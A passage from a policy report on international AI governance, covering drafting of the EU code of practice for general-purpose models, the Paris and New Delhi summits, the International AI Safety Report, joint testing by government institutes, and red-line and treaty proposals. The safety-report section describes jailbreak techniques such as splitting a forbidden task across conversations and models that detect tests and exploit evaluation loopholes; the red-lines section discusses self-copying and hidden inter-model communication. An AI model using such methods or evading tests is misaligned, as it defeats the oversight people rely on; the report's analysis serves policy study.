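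This could leave the public with less information than companies promised in the Seoul commitments. The code does not require a company to publish even a summary of its framework if the company concludes that publication would not reduce risk. Most large developers had already published frameworks by then, so few are likely to use this exemption soon.

The AI Office, by contrast, receives nearly everything. Companies must send it their unredacted framework within five working days of approving it. They must also send a report on each model by the time of release, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test. The drafting therefore shifted disclosure from the public to the regulator. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how well the AI Office can read the reports critically, because independent researchers will not be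 able to check its work.

### Outside evaluation in four versions

Fear of licensing explains much of what happened to the rule on outside evaluation. Suppose a company has trained a model that finds software flaws better than any model on the European market. The company has its own security specialists and wants to release the model in two months.

The November 2024 draft would have required a company to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The testers could have come from the AI Office or a private organisation. The draft did not define "sufficient", and the chairs asked participants when outside testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

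The December draft required a company to involve outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. The company in the example would have needed outside assessors for cyberattacks, because its model is better at them than any rival model. It could have assessed the other risks alone if its model was unremarkable in those areas. If it looked for qualified assessors in good faith and found none, it could have relied on its own tests and explained why.

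In explaining this change, the chairs noted that some participants had wanted stricter rules and others had wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified assessors and feared "a de facto pre-approval regime". The chairs replied that the results would go into a report due only at the time of release, and that a company was free to disagree with its assessors. They had also moved the report's deadline because of the concern about pre-approval. The first draft had asked companies to send their reports to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", which some providers saw as asking for permission.

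In March 2025 the chairs reversed the default, requiring a company to obtain an independent assessment before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised much of the third draft but welcomed this change, saying that the new wording made it harder for providers to exempt themselves.

The final code keeps that starting point but moves the rule from a separate commitment to an appendix on testing. For each systemic risk, both the company's own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model. The code allows two exceptions to external testing. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on relevant tests. The company in the example could not use this exception for cyberattacks, and new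 frontier models will seldom qualify because they usually outperform their predecessors. The second applies if a company searches early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The third draft required outsiders to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final text requires only the evaluations. The evaluators in the example would test how well the model breaks into computers, but the code would not require them to judge whether the company's safeguards and security plans were adequate as a whole. The code does call for giving evaluators access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and it considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests.

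Evaluators cannot stop a release in any of the four versions of the code. The first draft came closest to allowing it, because it asked companies to state when their decisions would "require authorisation from external actors". The final code asks companies to describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence their decisions.

### The ten proposals in the code

| Proposal | First draft | Final code |
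|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Taken up | Taken up |
| Capability thresholds | Taken up, with levels set by companies | Taken up, with levels set by companies |
| Published safety frameworks | Taken up, with redactions | Taken up, but only as a summary and where necessary |
| Independent assessment | Taken up, without a clear minimum | Taken up for model testing, with two exceptions |
| Incident reporting | Taken up, including near misses | Taken up, with deadlines but without separate reports of near misses |
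| Red lines | Left out | Left out |
| Licensing | Weakened to a statement of when a company needs outside authorisation | Left out |
| Limits on computing power or pace | Left out | Left out |
| International agency | Left out | Left out |
| Capacity-building | Left out | Left out |

The lower half of the table reflects the code's legal limits more than disagreement among its drafters. A code under Article 56 can spell out duties already in the Act, but the Act does not create a licence for models or cap the computing power used to train them. The Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, in a separate article that the code does not cover. It uses the threshold of 10^25 operations to determine which models receive extra scrutiny, not to limit their size.

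### Who influenced the text

The most common complaint was that large American developers had privileged access and therefore too much influence over the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, made this complaint in April 2025, citing the separate workshops. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that the inequality begins with the AI Act itself, which gives model providers a leading role in drafting and everyone else a supporting one. The Commission could therefore say that it was following the law, though the law did not require it to wait until the last round to hold the extra workshops for civil society.

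The chairs' notes to the second draft provide some evidence of unequal influence, which unequal access alone does not prove. The chairs linked three changes to objections from providers: the narrower rule on outside assessment, the later deadline for model reports, and the easier terms for publication. All three favoured the companies. On outside assessment, the chairs also recorded that other participants strongly supported mandatory testing.

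The evidence about later changes is weaker because the third draft's commitments and the final chapter do not include explanations of this kind. One way to look for influence is to compare what industry asked for with what it received. The paper in the German lobbying register objected to targets for engineering hours, and the targets were removed. It opposed assessments every six months of whether a company was following its framework and whether the framework was adequate, and the final code normally requires these once a year. It also objected to "non-restrictive" access for outside researchers after a model's release, and the final text refers to "adequate" access for outside evaluators.

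Industry lost other arguments. The same paper proposed that companies assess only the model itself and leave the products built on it to other rules. The final code requires companies to consider the tools and software that people are likely to connect to a model, which greatly affect what an agent can do. It also requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions, whereas the paper proposed updates only after major changes in risk. Industry's influence on the code was therefore partial, and even its successes may have had other causes. For example, a chair could have dropped the numerical targets simply because they were bad measures.

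Companies also objected more broadly that the code went beyond the Act and cost too much to follow. The first objection had some basis, because Freshfields, a law firm that did not help write the code, found that the first draft contained obligations that the Act did not. On cost, Brundage judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly comply with even the most demanding requirements, though he added that this did not make the draft good. His assessment is useful because the strictest rules apply to only a few companies, nearly all of them large.

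Rights groups argued that the code was getting worse. The Ada Lovelace Institute said that the third draft's safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft", and cited the shorter list of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers. It also said that the code drew largely on what companies already did or had promised in international agreements. The complaint about whistleblowers also applies to the final code. The first draft required companies to set up reporting channels and protect the people who used them. The third kept a commitment not to retaliate against workers who contacted the authorities, and the final code mentions non-retaliation only as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. EU law on whistleblowers still applies, so the change most affects staff whom that law does not cover.

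The US government also opposed the draft code, in a letter its mission to the EU sent to the Commission in April 2025. This was after the third draft and before the final text, so American pressure could have contributed to the last round of changes, but no public document connects the letter to a particular clause. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025.

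The chairs defended their approach mainly as proportionate, writing that rules should be stricter where the risk is greater and should leave room for methods not yet invented. This is a reason for flexible wording in general, but it does not explain why the rules on publication became looser while those on incident reporting became tighter. A likely explanation is that the Act itself requires companies to report serious incidents but not to publish safety reports. Providers could therefore object to publication as an addition to the law, as the chairs recorded, but could only argue about the details of incident reporting.

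### Signatories and enforcement

By March 2026, 24 model providers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Several of them do not have a model with systemic risk, so only the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to them, not the safety rules. The code still covers much of the frontier, since most of the leading American developers have signed. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories in August 2025.

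Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and Meta has continued to oppose it in public. Article 55 still requires Meta to assess risks and report serious incidents, but as a non-signatory it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It described other parts of the rules as harmful to innovation and objected in particular to those on copyright. Its partial signature shows that a developer can oppose much of the code while accepting its rules on catastrophic risk.

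For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. The AI Office said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

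Once enforcement began, the Commission could judge a signatory that missed a deadline in the code against a clear standard the company had accepted. A company that had not signed, such as Meta, could dispute the standard but might face more requests for information while it did so. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, a short time to investigate a complex model, so the number of fines would be a poor measure of the code's effect.

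Outsiders will find it hard to judge that effect because companies send their full safety and incident reports to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information. If a company reported a breach to the AI Office on the twentieth day instead of the fifth, the public would probably learn of the delay only if the Commission acted or someone leaked the report.

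## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 and 2026

The AI summits that began at Bletchley continued in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi a year later. Bletchley had focused on the dangers of frontier models, but Paris gave more attention to investment, jobs and energy use, and New Delhi concentrated on access to AI and its use in developing countries. Far more governments endorsed the texts from these two summits than had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, though the later texts contain almost nothing about frontier models. Much of the technical work on safety moved to a scientific report and a network of government testing institutes, both of which grew out of the earlier summits.

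### Paris: a broader agenda

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. A working group on AI governance spent seven months preparing for it, with members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes a search for consensus across the field, from technical standards to public policy. Safety frameworks were one of many subjects on the group's list.

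Governments settled the Paris summit's statement before their leaders arrived. EU members voted unanimously on 6 February to endorse it, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), and the summit opened on 10 February. Between those dates, EU officials circulated the text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which was already marked as ready for adoption.

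In the statement, governments set priorities that included narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets and making AI environmentally sustainable. Safety appears mainly in a list of qualities that AI should have. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada calls for AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe", secure and trustworthy. A short passage commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but adds no new duty for developers.

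President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Business Standard reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union had signed the statement at the first count. China had signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom had not.

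Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. He also warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The speech explains the administration's attitude better than its refusal to sign the summit statement, since the statement regulated nothing. The United States probably objected to the statement's promise of faster progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it rejected five months later in the UN's cybersecurity talks, but it did not publish a list of the passages it disliked.

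Britain at first gave no reason for not signing the statement. A government spokesperson later said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vance had the opposite concern, that governments would do too much. Many commentators suspected that Britain did not want to break with the new American administration. Britain later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on global governance or national security, and this gives their suspicion some support.

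### The promises due in Paris

The companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had until the Paris summit to do so. The deadline had some effect, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first half of February 2025. But the summit did not examine the frameworks, name the companies that had missed the deadline, or set a date for a further round.

At the Seoul summit, governments had agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The Paris statement contains none, so companies continued to set their own.

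### New Delhi: seven pillars

India organised the AI Impact Summit around seven themes, which it called chakras, with a working group for each. The declaration has the same structure, with sections on access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy-efficient systems.

Each section of the declaration mentions at least one initiative that countries may join or use. Governments "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic resources such as computing power. In the section on security, they recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and advice. The initiatives are all voluntary, and the declaration includes no funding for them.

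News reports usually say that 88 countries endorsed the declaration, but that figure includes international organisations, according to *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) from the official broadcaster, News On AIR. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. The embassy's list includes twelve African countries, compared with three at Bletchley. It also includes Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, which suggests that endorsing the declaration committed countries to little.

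Developers at the summit made separate voluntary promises to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages and local settings. These promises could make models more useful and reliable outside English-speaking countries, but they did not extend the Seoul commitments on severe risks. NewsX reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the infrastructure investment commitments made during the event at over $250 billion.

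### What changed in the wording

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI should be safe; the text commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits | The words "safe", "safety" and "risk" do not appear; governments recognise "security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Sovereignty | Countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" | Governments will cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty" |
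| Access | Governments will narrow digital divides and help developing countries build capacity | Governments recognise the importance of affordable access for all countries and note a voluntary charter |
| Human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals | Both appear | Neither appears |

The Paris statement includes only two of the ten proposals, capacity-building and published safety frameworks, both in weakened form. The New Delhi declaration includes only capacity-building, also in weakened form.

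Two of the declaration's section titles changed during the preparations. "Safe and Trusted AI" in India's programme became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". The new titles were already in a revised draft dated 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which matches the adopted text apart from small corrections. Any bargaining over the titles must have happened before that draft, and no public document shows who asked for the changes.

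The United States endorsed this text but rejected the idea behind the summits. On 20 February, the day before India announced the result, Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026). He spoke at a session on American AI exports.

The US government gave no public reason for endorsing the declaration, but the wording suggests several. The text protects national sovereignty, favours voluntary measures led by industry and gives no international body a role in overseeing AI. It omits the references to the Sustainable Development Goals and to inclusion that the administration resisted elsewhere. Kratsios wanted other countries to adopt American AI quickly, and a declaration supporting wide adoption serves that aim. Refusing to sign would also have annoyed India,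 a large potential customer, for no obvious gain.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley wanted a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it. According to the UK government (2025), the British AI Security Institute is providing the secretariat until governments agree on a long-term international host.

Bengio, as chair, has the final decision on scope, authors and wording under the rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, Bengio decides, and dissenting members may have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix. A government can therefore register an objection but cannot block a finding, whereas most texts in this field require consensus.

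More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. Its reviewers also included outside specialists, a group of senior researchers, civil society groups, and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The companies therefore commented on an assessment of their own products, though the writing team had full discretion over the content.

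Bengio said the United States commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. It had supported the first edition a year earlier. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision, so it is unclear whether the administration objected to the findings or was avoiding another international commitment. China nominated a panel member.

The 2024 rules require reports to be neutral on policy and to make no recommendations. The rules do not explain why, but this neutrality allows governments that disagree about regulation to support a common account of the science. It also prevents the *International AI Safety Report 2026* from advising governments on how to resolve the "evidence dilemma" it describes. Governments that act early may choose measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

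The report's scope narrowed between its first and second editions, while the summits' agenda widened. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid overlapping with the UN's scientific panel.

Its main finding about safeguards is that they have improved but still fail too often. Developers' own figures show that the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high when attackers had ten attempts. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Some methods are simple, such as dividing a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and asking each in a separate conversation, so that no single answer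 reveals the purpose.

Developers can combine several imperfect defences. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter its inputs and outputs. People can also oversee the model, though they tend to trust automated systems too much and cannot review millions of conversations. Each defence may catch something the others miss, but an attacker may still get past all of them.

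Most of these defences are much weaker for open-weight models. Anyone can retrain such a model to undo its refusals and run it where the developer cannot monitor it, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Filtering harmful material out of the training data works better because the model never learns it. This can make a model ten times more resistant to harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, although it may also remove useful knowledge.

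The report found that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. This matters for the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models, which relies on such tests. In 2025 several developers added safeguards before release because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. No international rule required this precaution.

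The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Its judgment that then-current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control applies to an older generation of models.

### The network of institutes

Ten government bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement that led to the network and were potential members, but the American organisers chose Kenya for the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The network's mission statement (2024) set out four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion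 of countries at all levels of development.

The members first checked whether they could measure models consistently. In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. On school mathematics, Singapore initially scored the model at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

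The three teams' scores varied even more on a reading test, with 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions. These were easy benchmarks with no bearing on catastrophic risk, but the result matters for capability thresholds. If a rule required stronger safeguards above a score of 80, the same model would have needed them according to the American test but not the other two.

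Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and Britain led tests on cyberattacks.

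The agents behaved less safely than chatbots had in the previous exercise. One agent passed at most about 57% of the safety tests in any language and the other about 35%, whereas the best earlier results had reached about 99%. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. The institutes also tried using other AI models to judge the agents' behaviour. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that these judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were usually more lenient. In the cyber tests, faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that agents failed, so the scores may have understated what the agents could do.

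The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third. It remained in the network, and the Australian Department of Industry recorded that American officials attended the directors' meeting in July 2025.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Trade press coverage, such as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), pointed out that the new name omits "safety".

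National bodies had already made similar changes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, removed "Safety Institute" from the name of its research consortium and redirected it towards innovation and adoption.

The network's work changed less than its new name suggests. Its first joint test already dealt with measurement methods, and it kept working on cyberattacks by AI agents after the name change. The largest loss was in ambition, since its founding mission included helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to reduce them.

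All ten founding members still belonged to the network when it met in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network had just completed its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. The members plan to work on agents next. The guidance could make independent assessment more reliable where a law or company policy already calls for it, but the network cannot require a developer to submit a model.

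### Two explanations for the shift

Many safety researchers think governments dropped the subject because of competition and pressure from industry. A commentary in The Straits Times chiefly blamed the United States for the sidelining of safety in Paris, and reported the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that the summit had turned to "commercial opportunities". *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* links the wider divisions over governance to geopolitical rivalry and the arrival of strong open-weight models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released one such model, R1, three weeks before the Paris summit.

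American pressure can explain only part of the change. The Paris working group began work on its broad agenda around mid-2024, several months before Donald Trump won the presidential election. France also had commercial reasons for the change, including a national AI industry that Macron wanted to promote.

The other explanation is that a wider group of countries brought different priorities. António Guterres told the Paris summit that most developing nations were "left out in the cold", according to remarks published by the United Nations. A country with few computers and no AI developers may reasonably care more about access to the technology than about the safeguards on a model built in California. In consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue, governments ranked help for poorer countries first, which is consistent with this explanation.

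This explains why access became prominent, but not why safety had to be dropped. UNESCO's 193 members had adopted a text in 2021 that included both help for poorer countries and testing before release. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Vaishnaw himself called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to dangerous capability thresholds. If developing countries had dictated the New Delhi text, they would probably have obtained more than a voluntary charter with no funding.

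The difference between the two summits also counts against wider membership as the main cause. The Paris statement had dozens of signatories, many of them developing countries, and kept the word "safe". The New Delhi text, which the United States agreed to endorse, dropped it. The desire for an American signature is therefore the more plausible reason for that omission, although only the negotiating record could confirm it.

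### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Governments, businesses, researchers and civil society groups can take part in consultations beforehand, known as the Road to Geneva. Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will coordinate the preparations as the Swiss government's delegate.

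The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs and has ruled out sponsor influence over the agenda or the political outcome (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second restores the reference to safety that was missing from New Delhi, but applies it to how people use AI. It remains unclear whether the summit will return to how companies build and test frontier models.

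## Proposals for red lines, treaties and an international agency

Campaigners and researchers have proposed banning some types of frontier model, limiting the computing power used to train them and creating an international agency to inspect them. None of the international texts adopted since 2023 does any of these things. The proposals differ in how much they would forbid. Red lines would rule out particular uses or behaviours and leave other AI development alone, while the strictest draft treaty would stop companies from training more capable general-purpose models.

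### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". CeSIA and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, run the campaign.

By the summer of 2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed. They included 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers, among them Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but their companies did not sign. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed as an organisation. The signatures show wide concern but do not commit any government to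 act.

The campaign gives examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It divides them into two groups:

- Uses, meaning what people may do with AI. The examples are letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control, mass surveillance, passing off an AI system as a person, sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation involving children, and manipulating whole populations with superhuman powers of persuasion.
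- Behaviours, meaning what an AI system can do. These include disrupting critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and copying or significantly improving itself without human authorisation. Another would prohibit developing any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it.

This openness made the Call easy to sign, since people worried about surveillance and people worried about extinction could support the same text. It also left governments the hardest task, agreeing on specific red lines.

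The campaign argues that red lines are achievable because even rival states want to avoid disasters that cross borders. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. This precedent suggests that rivals can cooperate, but it is weaker evidence that inspection would work for AI. Nerve agent stockpiles are easier to inspect for because they are easy to recognise and have no peaceful use, whereas many of a model's dangerous abilities also have legitimate uses.

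### How matters stand against the deadline

The Call wanted enforceable rules by the end of 2026, but the campaign's plan would only have started negotiations by then. The campaign hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and define them more clearly at the UN's Global Dialogue in July. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would launch them. The Council of Europe's treaty took two years to negotiate and has still not entered into force, so even starting talks was an ambitious goal.

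The first step failed, because the New Delhi declaration contains no red lines. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the Call asked for, and there was no public sign of a resolution or ministerial statement opening talks on one. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported an appeal that would give governments until late 2027 to establish AI safety safeguards.

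Two specialised bodies have done some preparatory work. UNESCO's network of civil society groups and academics has a subgroup on red lines. In a March 2026 report, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons ban, began listing ways AI could be misused in its field. Its work is probably the more useful of the two, because a binding treaty already prohibits chemical weapons.

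The campaign also held six workshops in five countries. It reports that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and cyberattacks, came up in each, and treats this as a sign of growing agreement. But the campaign organized the workshops itself, and agreeing on what to ban within an area is much harder than agreeing that the area is dangerous.

### Why a behaviour is harder to prohibit than a use

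The most detailed attempt to define red lines was a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, in London on 4 December 2025. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries discussed which risks were unacceptable. They came from governments, universities, civil society, frontier AI companies and bodies such as the OECD. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they identified seven areas of risk but did not fully agree on the red lines within them.

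Weapons of mass destruction were among the easier subjects. Several participants wanted to apply the existing treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to AI through court rulings, to avoid negotiating a new and possibly weaker treaty. For manipulation, participants suggested controlled studies that compare what people can do alone, what they can do with an AI system's help, and what the system can do by itself. A regulator could then set a red line at a certain amount of added ability.

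No comparable treaty or test covers loss of control. The participants discussed banning models that update their own weights while in use, banning hidden communication between models, and denying advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud services.

Losing control of AI is difficult to ban because nobody chooses to do it, whereas a ban on a use applies to a decision by a person or an organisation. For example, a government that gives an AI system the authority to launch nuclear missiles has to issue orders and install equipment, and officials can be held responsible. Such a ban is still hard to check, because the person meant to decide may approve every recommendation without thinking. But it is clear who must obey the rule and what they must not do.

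A ban on a behaviour has to apply before a model misbehaves, because acting afterwards may be too late. If a treaty prohibited models from copying themselves without permission, testers could put a model in a closed computer system and see whether it tried. An attempt would be a violation, but the lack of one wouldn't prove the model safe, since it might have had no reason to copy itself or might have recognised the test. Banning the ability instead would remove the need to predict what the model would do, but that ability relies on ordinary skills that many useful agents need, such as copying files and renting servers.

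Participants also said that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary. They warned that a capable model denied access to a resource might gain access anyway or persuade a person to help. Governments, they added, might claim exemptions for national security and present superficial human oversight as sufficient.

Most Roundtable participants preferred to build red lines into public procurement, sector regulations and model laws rather than wait for a treaty. They strongly supported mandatory external testing before release. One proposal was for governments to set safety requirements and license private organisations to check whether models meet them. Failure could lead to the loss of an operating licence. The Roundtable could not adopt any of these measures and hoped that meetings in 2026 would take them up, beginning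 with the New Delhi summit. That summit did not address any of them.

### A framework convention and a ban on large training runs

Treaties could also regulate how developers build models. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments agree on aims and procedures first and negotiate most of the obligations later. It was written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, provides a full treaty text with numerical limits. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental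 tasks.

| | CIGI framework convention | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Prevent AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to global public safety, and enforce common standards | Do not develop superintelligence or allow anyone else to, and stop research that leads towards it |
| Threshold | Four tiers of estimated risk | No training above 10^24 operations; approval needed between 10^22 and 10^24 |
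| Verification | States cooperate with monitoring of AI facilities; the procedures need further development | Inspections, chip tracking, interviews with researchers, intelligence and whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | States enforce the standards at home; the procedures need further development | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| Exit | Not specified in the outline of the convention | Twelve months' notice, and removal or disabling of large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

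The CIGI proposal follows the method of the UN climate convention, under which countries agreed on general aims in 1992 and added specific targets later. It lists nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing AI's economic benefits to its military use. The first would deal with catastrophic risks and sort AI systems into four tiers:

1. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules.
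2. Systems with manageable risk would need a licence from a national authority that applied common standards. These could include outside safety tests and protection of the model's weights.
3. Systems with a higher but tolerable risk could exist only in a joint international laboratory.
4. Nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until better safeguards existed.

Under this system, politicians would decide how much risk to accept and scientists would estimate the risk of each model. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. A weakness of the plan is that nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a frontier model.

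A framework convention can attract many signatures because it requires little at first, but governments may never agree on the later protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour such a convention provided it combines a wide scope with specific obligations where states already agree. Without such obligations, it could resemble the Council of Europe's treaty, a framework convention that creates no duty aimed at frontier models.

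MIRI's draft leaves far fewer details to be decided later. Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to report the code, data and expected number of operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. People could keep running existing models, including those trained above the limit, but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

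A country could leave the treaty, but it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and the equipment to make more. It could still face military action if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues included these terms partly because North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They acknowledge that the terms are stricter than any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

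The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Cass-Beggs and colleagues consider one a small possibility within the next few years and say governments should prepare for it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt that could last decades. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that accepted that estimate might still doubt that this treaty would reduce the danger.

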